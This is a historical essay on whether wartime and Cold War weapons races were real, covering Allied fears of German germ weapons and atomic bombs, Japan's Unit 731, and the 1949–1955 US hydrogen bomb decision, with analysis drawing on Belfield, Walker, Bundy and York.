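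This claim attributed recklessness to belligerents in general, with no exception for a government that had the means and declined to use them, as the United States itself would do. Stimson passed the advice to President Roosevelt in April. He called germ warfare "dirty business" but thought the country must be ready. He suggested putting a civilian agency in charge, partly so that the public would not suspect the War Department of planning to use the weapon. Roosevelt agreed in May.

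The agency's director, George Merck, ran the drug company of that name. His secret report of October 1945, *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*, was candid about how little the Americans knew. Because the intelligence was so "meager", his staff concluded that the collecting agencies might not have been properly alerted to the subject. They sent new instructions to military attachés around the world, and when these produced nothing, Merck's intelligence director went abroad himself. Doctors tested prisoners' blood for signs that the enemy had immunised its soldiers, and found nothing significant. Merck's staff mostly took these results as a reason to look harder, rather than as weak evidence that there was no German programme.

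In mid-December 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Germany might be planning to use germ weapons. The rockets and flying bombs then under construction across the Channel seemed a possible way to deliver them to Britain. Geissler and Guillemin name the suspected agents as anthrax and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. A special subcommittee under Merck found the intelligence inconclusive but took the warning seriously, in effect judging German capability by the Allies' own research, which had progressed far enough to show that such an attack was feasible.

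The warning had two results. American laboratories and drug companies made enough of a vaccine against the toxin to protect the troops who would land in France, though commanders never had to issue it. The War Department also took over the programme, which early in 1944 had acquired a plant in Indiana for larger-scale production. By the end of the war, almost 3,900 service personnel were working in the programme. Unlike the production plant, the vaccine threatened nobody, so it was a sensible precaution even if the chance of an attack was small.

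British and American intelligence lost confidence in the threat during 1944. In September, British analysts wrote that they had little confidence in any of the recent reports on Germany (Biological Warfare Intelligence Committee's *Periodical Summary No. 1* (1944)), and by the end of the year American intelligence increasingly thought the reports were baseless. The American programme nevertheless kept growing until Japan surrendered, and research continued well into the Cold War, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

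### Hitler's ban

After the war, Allied teams questioned nearly all the known German specialists and examined their files. The specialists' accounts agreed, according to the Biological Warfare Intelligence Committee's *German Biological Warfare* (1945). Germany had no germ weapons ready for use against people, mainly because Hitler had forbidden them.

Geissler and Guillemin trace the ban through the German records. When the beetle report reached Hitler in the spring of 1942, he ordered that "no preparations for bacterial warfare are to be made by us" and demanded extreme efforts on defence. He gave the same answer in October 1942 to reports that the Soviet Union was preparing to use plague and anthrax. Kliewe argued that Germany could not retaliate unless it began preparing at once. Much the same argument had persuaded Stimson, but Hitler still refused.

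Germany's limited research on germ weapons had little money and no single leader. An army committee that included Kliewe dealt with military defence, while Kurt Blome, a senior Nazi medical official, ran a separate civilian network of seven centres under Hermann Göring. US naval intelligence concluded in 1947 that Hitler's opposition to the work had held it back more than any lack of scientific ability.

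Hitler's ban was not completely effective, as the beetles show. Eduard May, who directed an SS insect laboratory at Dachau, reported in September 1944 on research into whether mosquitoes could be used to spread malaria on a large scale, and how to counter this. The biologist Klaus Reinhardt, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Nazi Scientists Wanted to Use Mosquitoes to Send Diseases Behind Enemy Lines*, thinks that Hitler's demand for extreme efforts on defence gave officials a way round the ban. However, The Trench's *Debunking the myth of Nazi mosquito-borne biological weapons* defends Geissler's conclusion that the SS had no secret offensive programme. May's experiments are hard to classify because research on defence requires some study of attack, a point Merck also made about the American work. Whether the experiments were offensive or defensive, they were preliminary and began only in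 the last year of the war, so Germany was far behind the Allies.

The historian Frank Snowden made a more serious accusation in 2006, arguing that the German army had flooded the Pontine Marshes south of Rome in 1943 to give Italian civilians malaria. Malaria cases in the province rose to four times their 1941 level. But Geissler and Guillemin found no order to spread disease, and the two malaria experts whom Snowden blamed arrived only after the flooding had begun, to advise on protecting German troops. The flooding also had an obvious military purpose, to block Allied tanks and trucks.

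Hitler's motives are uncertain. He was afraid of germs, and probably of retaliation too. Moral scruples are an unlikely explanation, since his government murdered millions of civilians and let doctors infect prisoners with malaria at Dachau. Allied planners had good reason to fear his intentions, but they were wrong to treat his general cruelty as evidence about a particular programme. Someone who said in 1942 that the Nazis accepted no ethical limits would have described the regime accurately but misjudged its approach to germ weapons.

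### The belief about nerve agents

Germany did have one weapon the Allies lacked, the nerve agent tabun. Its chemists had discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936, and its factories made thousands of tons during the war. The Allies learned of this only in the last weeks of the fighting in Europe. According to a well-known story, Hitler did not use it because he believed the Allies had nerve agents too.

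Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical firm IG Farben who oversaw production, testified after the war that he had met Hitler in May 1943 and told him that other countries probably knew of tabun, because related chemistry had appeared in published papers and patents. He said Hitler then broke off the conversation. This is Ambros's own account, and as a defendant at Nuremberg he had good reason to claim he had discouraged Hitler from using the weapon.

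Documents from February 1945 are better evidence. After the bombing of Dresden, Hitler asked whether Germany should renounce the Geneva Protocol and other treaties. The naval staff replied that this would give the enemy a welcome pretext for chemical warfare, and that Allied air superiority would make Germany the loser. General Alfred Jodl, chief of the armed forces' operations staff, gave Hitler much the same advice on 23 February, and Hitler accepted it. Geissler and Guillemin add that the Germans presumed the Allies had nerve gas.

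The false belief probably existed, but neither recorded argument depended on it. The Allies controlled the air and had plenty of mustard gas, which alone could have done enormous damage. The belief made abandoning restraint even less attractive. The case is still unusual in the history of technology races because an exaggerated idea of the enemy's capability favoured restraint.

### Japan and Unit 731

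Japan was developing and using germ weapons, as the Allies feared Germany would. From 1936 an army unit under the doctor Shiro Ishii, later known as Unit 731, developed them near Harbin in occupied Manchuria. Its staff deliberately infected prisoners, dissected some alive, and killed thousands. In 1940 and 1941 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas and grain on at least four Chinese cities, and about a hundred people died in Ningbo alone, according to *Black death rain*, a post on the historian's blog Airminded. A larger campaign in 1942 also infected Japanese soldiers, thousands of them by one prisoner's account.

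All three parts of a recklessness claim would have been true of Japan's programme, yet it seems to have had little influence on Allied decisions. Chinese officials told Allied governments about the plague attacks by the spring of 1942, but Western experts were unconvinced. The Americans did take precautions against Japan, guarding food and water in Hawaii. When Japanese balloons began landing in North America late in the war, they tested the wreckage for germs and found none. But the precedents Merck cited for the American programme were German, and a German threat led to its expansion in 1944.

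Merck's report of October 1945 stated that no military power had used germ warfare beyond the scale of sabotage. When the War Department released a version in January 1946, it had to add a note that Japan had made "definite progress" between 1936 and 1945 (Papers Past). The Allies had paid most attention to Germany, whose programme was smaller than Japan's.

American investigators then questioned Ishii and his colleagues, who wanted protection from prosecution in return for their results. Officials in Washington decided that the data were more valuable than a trial, and by 1948 they had in effect agreed to keep the information in intelligence channels and away from war crimes prosecutors. Edwin Hill, a scientist from the American germ-warfare centre at Camp Detrick, wrote in December 1947 that American laboratories could not have obtained such data because of scruples about human experimentation.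 The United States had respected that limit but was now rewarding people who had ignored it. When the Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen for germ warfare at Khabarovsk in December 1949, American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda, although the central charges were true.

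## The race against a German atomic bomb, 1939–1945

Britain and the United States set out to build an atomic bomb because their scientists feared that Germany would have one first. Germany led the field at the start. In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms can split when neutrons strike them, a process that physicists soon called fission. If each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, the resulting chain reaction could power a reactor or, in principle, a bomb.

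Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, considers the fear of a German bomb reasonable. Germany had first-rate laboratories, a powerful industry and the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg. Heisenberg toured American universities in the summer of 1939 and refused repeated job offers, and his hosts concluded that he would serve his country in a war. In June 1939 the physicist Siegfried Flügge discussed the practical use of nuclear energy in a leading German journal. Germany had also gained Europe's most productive uranium mine when it took over Czechoslovakia, and it then stopped selling the ore.

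Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret. He tried restraint first, asking colleagues outside Germany early in 1939 to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in April. That month, two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives.

### From Einstein's letter to the Manhattan Project

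Szilard then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Einstein (1939) wrote that he understood Germany had stopped the uranium sales, perhaps because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German diplomat, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American research on uranium. This was thin evidence of a weapons programme, but von Weizsäcker did join the German project.

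The letter's requests were modest, though it is often remembered as a call for a crash programme. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Einstein and Szilard wanted a liaison between the government and the physicists, a supply of good ore and, indirectly, money for research. Roosevelt did not receive the letter until October. He appointed a committee, which began with a grant of $6,000, and by November 1941 the government had spent only about $300,000 on fission.

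The British moved faster. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, explained to the government how a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, could make a "super-bomb". In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they admitted that they had no information about any German work, and thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had had the idea. But they argued that the theory was in print, that no shelter would protect a city, and that the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one. If Britain waited for proof that Germany had the bomb, it would be too late to start. By this reasoning, the lack of evidence of German work was no reassurance. Frisch and Peierls wanted the bomb as a deterrent, and doubted that Britain could properly use it because it would kill so many civilians.

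A British committee code-named MAUD reported in mid-1941 that a bomb was feasible and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. Its evidence about Germany was that the Germans had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, a rare form of water that helps a reactor run by slowing neutrons, though the committee thought it unlikely to be of immediate value in the war. The committee added that its own approach would occur to "any capable physicist", much as the American biologists of 1942 assumed that any nation at war would consider germs. It also gave a reason for going ahead that did not depend on Germany, which was that no nation would risk being without such a weapon even if the war ended first (Nuclear Museum's *MAUD Committee Report* (1941)).

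The British findings helped persuade Roosevelt to approve a larger effort in October 1941. On 6 November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) called for urgent development and estimated that bombs might be available in three or four years. The main text of its report did not mention a German bomb programme and referred to Germany only as a target, in a calculation that one to ten tons of uranium-235 would destroy its military and industrial sites.

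American fear of a German lead was acute by the summer of 1942, just before the army took charge of the work as the Manhattan Project. In June the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that he did "not see how we can catch up with the Germans" unless they had missed something or military action delayed them. Houghton found that guesses of the German lead ranged from six months to three years. Some were based on poor information. That June, Szilard passed on a third-hand report, originally from a German physicist's son, that the Germans had a chain reaction going, which they never achieved. Peter Debye, the former director of the Berlin physics institute, was a more reliable source. He had reported in 1940 that the authorities had forced him out and that nearly every German expert on atomic physics was passing through the building. This showed that Germany was interested but not how far its work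 had got.

### Why Germany did not build the bomb

About a hundred scientists worked on the German project, according to The New York Review of Books, and until the end of 1941 their work ran almost exactly parallel to that in Britain and the United States. Mark Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, calls it a nuclear weapons programme whose members understood its purpose. A 150-page report recommended that the Army Ordnance Office, which oversaw the work, move to industrial production. Army Ordnance refused because the war was going badly, materials were scarce and a bomb was a distant prospect. Research continued in laboratories, mostly on reactors. Heisenberg later estimated that Germany spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research and perhaps 200 or 300 million on rockets.

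Historians disagree about who made the decision and when. Houghton dates it to June 1942 and says Hitler had a part in it. Walker argues that Army Ordnance alone made it, more than half a year before scientists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that June. He traces the June date to a 1946 article in which Heisenberg exaggerated the importance of that meeting, where he had played a leading role. Walker's account is more convincing because he checked Heisenberg's article against the project's records.

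Heisenberg also implied that he and his colleagues had deliberately steered the research away from weapons. The writer Robert Jungk popularised this idea in the 1950s. Walker found no documents to support it, and he asked why scientists would have tried to prevent a bomb they believed nobody could finish before the war ended.

Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born American physicist who investigated the German bomb project for the US Army, blamed dictatorship for ruining German science. German reports show that the project's scientists knew a bomb needed fast neutrons and that plutonium, which a reactor can produce, would also explode, so Goudsmit was wrong to think they had mistaken a runaway reactor for a bomb. To slow neutrons in a reactor, German Army Ordnance chose heavy water over graphite, which the Americans used, because sufficiently pure graphite cost too much. David Irving was among those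 who instead blamed the physicist Walther Bothe for wrongly ruling out graphite, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had already found Bothe's error and told Army Ordnance before it made that choice.

Walker argues that until 1942 the Germans expected a short war and had no use for a weapon that would take years, and that afterwards they could not have finished one in time. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of Walker's later book, adds poor coordination and infighting as reasons Germany did not build a bomb. Reed also thinks Walker overrates what the Germans understood, since by November 1941 the British and Americans had already studied many practical problems of bomb design. But he agrees that a German bomb was always a remote possibility.

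On this evidence, German Army Ordnance turned down the bomb because of its cost and the time it would take, not out of restraint. The Allies overestimated what Germany could do and how hard it was trying, but nothing in the decision suggests they were wrong to expect Hitler to have few scruples if he got the weapon.

### Whether the Allies could have known in 1942

Some writers think that Britain knew before the Manhattan Project began that Germany's atomic work was still experimental. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) cites Jerome Brun, an informant at the Norwegian heavy-water plant, who reported that by the summer of 1942 the plant was shipping to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. The article takes this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental. That was true, but American work was also still at the laboratory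 stage that summer, and a German spy could have been falsely reassured in the same way.

A report that Germany had decided to give up on a bomb would have been much more useful. In a 1986 book, Arnold Kramish claimed that Paul Rosbaud, a spy for British intelligence, had sent his handlers such a report. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a conference paper, describes the claim as thinly documented. Even if Rosbaud sent the report, the Allies probably would not have trusted it. Heisenberg later said that when he visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941, he had tried to convey that the Germans were not building a bomb. Reed thinks the Allies would probably have taken such a message for disinformation and worked harder.

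### Strasbourg and Farm Hall

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took control of atomic intelligence in 1943. A mission code-named Alsos, with Goudsmit as its scientific head, followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had put several nuclear scientists on the university's staff. The scientists would not talk, but Goudsmit found many papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg (HistoryNet). He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

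Goudsmit was right about this even though he misunderstood part of the German work. That month a second-hand source told Alsos that Hahn's institute put the minimum mass of a bomb at eight tons. The source had confused a bomb with a reactor, and Goudsmit wrongly attributed the confusion to the whole German project.

After the war in Europe, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. According to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), when they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Heisenberg at first blamed the story on "some dilettante in America". Once they accepted it, they discussed why Germany had failed. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. This fits Walker's view that the scale of the task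 had put the Germans off.

Weizsäcker offered a more flattering explanation, that the physicists had not wanted to succeed "on principle". Hahn immediately said he did not believe it, and Erich Bagge, who had worked on separating uranium, later called the idea absurd, at least as an account of the whole group. The recordings are better evidence than the scientists' memoirs because the men did not know that anyone was listening, but they were already working out how to explain themselves. Several may sincerely have been glad that they had not given Hitler a bomb, but that would not show that they had tried to prevent it.

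### Who left and who stayed

By the end of 1944, the original reason for the Manhattan Project, the race against a German bomb, no longer applied. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the project's Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In the obituary *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

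Rotblat already had doubts. He recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets (Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*). Rotblat wrote this some forty years later and did not claim to remember the exact words, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge of the project. Rotblat kept working on the bomb after the dinner because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut.

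Rotblat gave several reasons why colleagues who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. Most often they told him they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

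Fear of a Japanese bomb was not among the reasons. Houghton notes that American intelligence had made little effort to look for one because it believed that Japan had too few physicists and lacked the necessary uranium and industry. Japan had been a possible target since at least May 1943, when the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. They recalled that the project had begun as a defence against Germany. The petition never reached him, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

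### A race with one runner

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, sees this history as a warning. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), he argues that the United States was racing alone, and that its scientists mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world earlier, perhaps by a decade. The Manhattan Project consumed 0.4 per cent of American national income in its peak year. No other power made a comparable effort during the war, and Belfield doubts that the United States would have paid for one in peacetime. He speculates that states might have found it easier to agree on controls if the bomb had arrived only after Stalin's death in 1953. His other main example is the missile gap, and critics have questioned whether two such cases are typical.

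Some of Belfield's details need correcting. Einstein did not ask for a Manhattan Project, and Hitler probably did not make the German decision in June 1942. Belfield also lists Heisenberg's inability to guarantee that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere among Germany's reasons, but that story comes from Speer's memoirs and concerns conversations held after Army Ordnance had already decided. Belfield quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, as saying that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to keep him quiet. Rotblat's own account mentions no such threat. It says the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed James Chadwick, the head of the British team, a false dossier that made Rotblat out to be a spy. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat hide his reasons for leaving.

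The central claim holds up better, at least from 1942 on. Before then both sides were competing, though Belfield considers the early contest too slow to count as a sprint. Walker agrees that without the fear of "Hitler's Bomb" no atomic bomb would have existed in the summer of 1945. He also doubts that the Soviet Union would have made a comparable effort without the American example. But a delay of ten years is a guess. The MAUD Committee expected every major power to want the bomb even in peacetime, and if it was right, the delay might have been much shorter.

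One reader objected that Belfield was judging the scientists with hindsight, when they had faced a possible Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons. Preston (2017), in a student thesis, similarly argues that the uncertainty was real until shortly before Germany surrendered, although Goudsmit had his answer about six months earlier. Belfield largely accepts the objection for 1939 to 1942, and calls the scientists "arguably right" to act as they did, given what they knew.

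The assurance game described earlier shows how strong this objection is. When restraining alone was worth 0, restraint was the better choice if p, the chance that the rival goes ahead, was below 1/3. Suppose instead that a German monopoly would be so terrible that restraining alone is worth −17. Restraint is then worth 4 − 21p and going ahead is worth 3 − p, so restraint is better only if p is below 1/20. Someone who put the chance of a German bomb at only one in ten would still have had good reason to build one.

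By the same calculation, the United States should have stopped at the end of 1944, when the chance of a German bomb had fallen almost to zero. It continued because its leaders had come to prefer being the only country with a bomb to a world in which nobody had one. Sole possession might end the war with Japan and would strengthen the United States against the Soviet Union. Belfield thinks stopping such a project is probably harder than never starting it.

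## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris, and President Truman announced the news on 23 September. Most officials had not expected a Soviet bomb for several more years. Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, complained to Truman that intelligence had missed the date by three years. At the end of the war, however, most American atomic scientists had estimated that the Soviet Union would need four or five years, according to Herbert York (1975) in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, thought that many officials had forgotten the scientists' estimate or had never heard it.

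Most proposals for an American response were for more and better atomic bombs, but one was for a new kind of weapon. The bombs of 1945 worked by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then usually called the superbomb or the Super, was meant to get its energy by fusing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite. Its builders could always add more deuterium, so its power would be limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry. Physicists had studied the theory since 1942 without finding a workable design.

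On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to make an effort on the hydrogen bomb comparable, if necessary, to the wartime atomic bomb project. "That is the way to stay ahead," he wrote in a memorandum. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson who was writing a history of nuclear decisions, quoted the memorandum in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

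### The advisory committee's two proposals

The commission put the question to its scientific advisers, whose chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. Eight of the nine advisers met on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight wanted to make that effort. They still supported other work on nuclear weapons, and the same report recommended studying how to produce more bomb material, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on "boosters", atomic bombs that use a little fusion fuel to burn more efficiently.

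Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the superbomb unconditionally. They argued that such a large weapon could not spare civilians and "might become a weapon of genocide". By holding back, the United States could provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war". They thought it far from certain that the Russians would have a superbomb within a decade. If the Russians did build one and use it, the large American stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparable reprisal.

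Bundy could find no solid reason that Oppenheimer or Conant ever gave for expecting the Soviet Union to follow the American example. This weakened their case but did not defeat it, because their argument about reprisals applied even if the Soviet Union did not follow that example.

The other two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but made American restraint conditional. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought instruments outside a country would very probably detect a test, even without inspectors. The full committee had already noted that only a test could show whether a design worked. A government that broke the pledge would therefore very probably be detected before it had a weapon it could trust, and the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

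The commission split three to two against building the superbomb, but its members agreed on several points in the memorandum that their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent to the president in November (Lilienthal, 1949). They agreed that the Russians knew the general ideas and could probably build the weapon in about the time the Americans would need, and that the United States could probably detect the first Russian test. They also agreed that the weapon might leave the United States more exposed than Russia, since a ship could carry a much larger bomb into a harbour than any aircraft could carry inland. Henry Smyth, one of the majority, added that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead.

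The two dissenters, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow through secret diplomatic channels about controls on weapons of mass destruction, and to build the superbomb if that failed and the military agreed. The memorandum and most of the other papers in the dispute are in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published collection of diplomatic records.

### "A government of atheists"

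Strauss made his own case to Truman on 25 November in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), which came with a numbered list of premises. He argued that the weapon was probably feasible and that the Soviet atomic test showed it was within Soviet competence. The Russians had certainly known the principle for years, he wrote, and development might take about two years, so a Russian project that had started some years earlier "may be well along to completion". He also thought moral objections were unlikely to stop "a government of atheists", and supported this premise with George Washington's warning that national morality could not survive without religion.

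He concluded from these premises that if the United States alone renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union could easily become its only owner. He also objected to announcing a renunciation. He argued that the Kremlin would not believe it, and that reversing it later during a crisis might look like a declaration of hostile intent.

Strauss's letter made a full recklessness claim, judging what limits the Soviets would observe as well as what they could build, but it cited no evidence that a Soviet hydrogen bomb project existed. He inferred one from what the Russians knew and how long they had known it. He also left out the secret approach to Moscow that he and Dean had recommended earlier that month, though he said the State Department should advise on the diplomatic consequences.

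His aims had also changed, at least on paper. In October he wanted to stay ahead, but in November he wrote that the United States must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". A government that wants to stay ahead has a reason to continue whether or not its rival stops, as in the prisoner's dilemma, while one that only wants to match its rival can stop if the rival does.

McMahon made a longer and angrier case in a letter to President Truman, written with his aide William Borden. Bundy found it still powerful more than thirty years later. McMahon accused the superbomb's opponents of inconsistency, since they called the weapon uniquely terrible but said that atomic bombs could do its work. By his figures, it would take 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one superbomb might. He saw no moral difference between the two weapons, or between Hiroshima and the firebombing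 of Tokyo.

He dismissed the Fermi–Rabi proposal as "a mere paper pledge" that abandoned three years of American insistence on inspection. He had heard that distant instruments might not detect the products of a fusion explosion. Even if they did, he asked what use it would be to know that the Russians were about to get the weapon if the United States was too far behind to catch up. This was the best objection to the proposal, and the answer depended on how long catching up would take.

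McMahon also noticed that some of the scientists who had correctly predicted an early Soviet atomic bomb were now saying that a Soviet superbomb might be a decade away. He estimated that Stalin might have one within three years, or even less than two. Like Strauss, he reasoned from Soviet skills and incentives and cited no report of an actual programme.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) made the military case in a single page, arguing that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. They were less sure than Strauss that the Soviet Union could build the weapon, saying only that it "may likewise be within the capability of the USSR".

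These advocates had other reasons for wanting the weapon. The physicist Edward Teller had been promoting it since the early 1940s, long before there was a Soviet bomb. The Joint Chiefs valued it as an offensive weapon that would make their plans more flexible. McMahon wrote that it should end all debate about whether strategic air power could win a war. Their fear of the Soviet Union may have been sincere, but several of them would probably have wanted the superbomb anyway.

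### Truman's seven-minute meeting

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson for advice. Secrecy hampered the work. George Kennan, Acheson's senior adviser on the subject, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. His own advisers all agreed that the United States had to assume the Russians were going ahead.

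By 19 January 1950 Truman had decided that the Joint Chiefs' paper "made good sense". The secret was leaking into the newspapers, and McMahon was hinting that Congress would react badly if Truman refused to build the bomb. Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, though he seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide.

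The three advisers met Truman on 31 January for seven minutes. Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard the story from Acheson soon afterwards, recalled that Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", that everyone nodded, and that Truman said, "In that case, we have no choice."

Truman had asked only whether the Russians were capable of building the bomb. Nobody had prepared an answer on whether they would accept a limit if the United States offered one. The papers he received in November mentioned Fermi and Rabi's condition, but nobody had developed it into a proposal he could accept or reject. Bundy found no evidence that Acheson had ever studied the condition.

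Truman gave the public a muted version in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), saying he had directed the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the superbomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to Lilienthal on 31 January 1950, he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

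Truman also ordered a review of American strategy in light of the "possible thermonuclear bomb capability of the Soviet Union". Lilienthal had hoped that such a review would come before any decision on the bomb. The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which quotes that phrase from Truman's directive and became one of the main statements of American Cold War policy. A later Pentagon memorandum, published by the State Department, warned that it would be "disastrous" if the Russians were first to have about a hundred hydrogen bombs ready for delivery.

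### The Soviet programme

Strauss was right that the Soviet Union was working on the weapon. In October 1945, days after The Times of London reported that a much more powerful bomb was possible, the Soviet secret police put the superbomb on a list of questions for Niels Bohr. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, passed on American ideas in the following years. In June 1948, sixteen months before the advisory committee met, the physicist Igor Tamm began leading a special theoretical group in Moscow, according to sakharov.space's *Cold War. Hydrogen Bomb*. One member, the young Andrei Sakharov, soon proposed a bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium.

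The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) says that the successful atomic test of August 1949 led the Soviet government to give work on the hydrogen bomb high priority. A formal order to build Sakharov's device, with a target date of 1954, followed in late February 1950, four weeks after Truman's announcement. The announcement may have hurried the order, but it cannot have started the work. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, Soviet leaders "did not need any persuasion" to build the hydrogen bomb.

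So Strauss was also right that moral objections would not stop the Soviets, but his reasoning was poor. Their atheism explains little, because moral objections did not stop the American government either, and its leaders were mostly Christians. The Allies had similarly drawn conclusions about the Nazi regime's germ weapons from its general character, and had been wrong.

Strauss was wrong about timing, since no Soviet hydrogen bomb was close to completion in 1949. He was also too optimistic about American progress. In August 1950, Los Alamos still could not say whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible or worth its cost (*Status of the Thermonuclear Program*, 1950). The breakthrough came early in 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found an arrangement in which a small atomic bomb could ignite any amount of fusion fuel. That May, a test code-named George confirmed that an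 atomic explosion could start a fusion reaction under ideal conditions.

| Date | Country | Test | Type | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | First true superbomb design, with liquid deuterium, but not a usable weapon | 10 megatons |
| 16 November 1952 | United States | King | Atomic bomb with no fusion fuel | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | Sakharov's layered bomb, with a limited amount of fusion fuel | 400 kilotons |
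| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | Superbomb with solid fuel, easily adapted for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | First Soviet superbomb | 1.6 megatons |

A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT and a megaton that of a million tons. (York dated the last test to 23 November and put its yield at a few megatons. The figures here are the ones now usually given.)

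The table explains a long-running confusion about how close the race was. Strauss counted Joe 4, tested only nine months after Mike, as the Soviet hydrogen bomb. He argued that if the United States had waited for that test before starting work, there was no reason to think it would have had time to catch up. But Joe 4 was a different kind of device from Mike and less powerful than King, a very large ordinary atomic bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) dates the Soviet test of a design corresponding to Mike's to 1955, three years after Mike. The advisory committee's majority had also been too hopeful in doubting that the Russians would have a superbomb within a decade, since the Soviet program took about six years.

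### Could a pause have worked?

York tested Strauss's warning by working out what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had not. He assumed that the Americans would have followed the rest of the advisory committee's advice, and so would still have improved their atomic bombs, tested boosters and had King by late 1952. They would have detected Joe 4 in August 1953, recognised it as partly a fusion bomb and started a crash programme.

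In what York called the "worst plausible" case, the Russians still test a superbomb in November 1955. The actual American programme took a little under three years from Truman's decision to Mike. At the same pace, a programme that started after Joe 4 would have tested a comparable device in April 1956. York thought September 1955 was possible, because computers had improved and the booster tests would have taught the Americans more about fusion. He argued that a few months either way would not have mattered much, since a country usually needs several years to go from a successful test to a large number of weapons. In the meantime the United States would have had far more atomic bombs.

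York thought it more likely that, without Mike, the Russians would have taken until 1957 or 1958. The test showed them that a much more powerful design existed, and its fallout might have given them clues about how it worked. This part of his argument is less secure, because they may not have needed the fallout. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* explains that it is still unsettled how Sakharov and his colleagues arrived at their 1955 design so quickly. York's answer to Strauss still holds in the worst plausible case, in which the Russians would not have been delayed at all.

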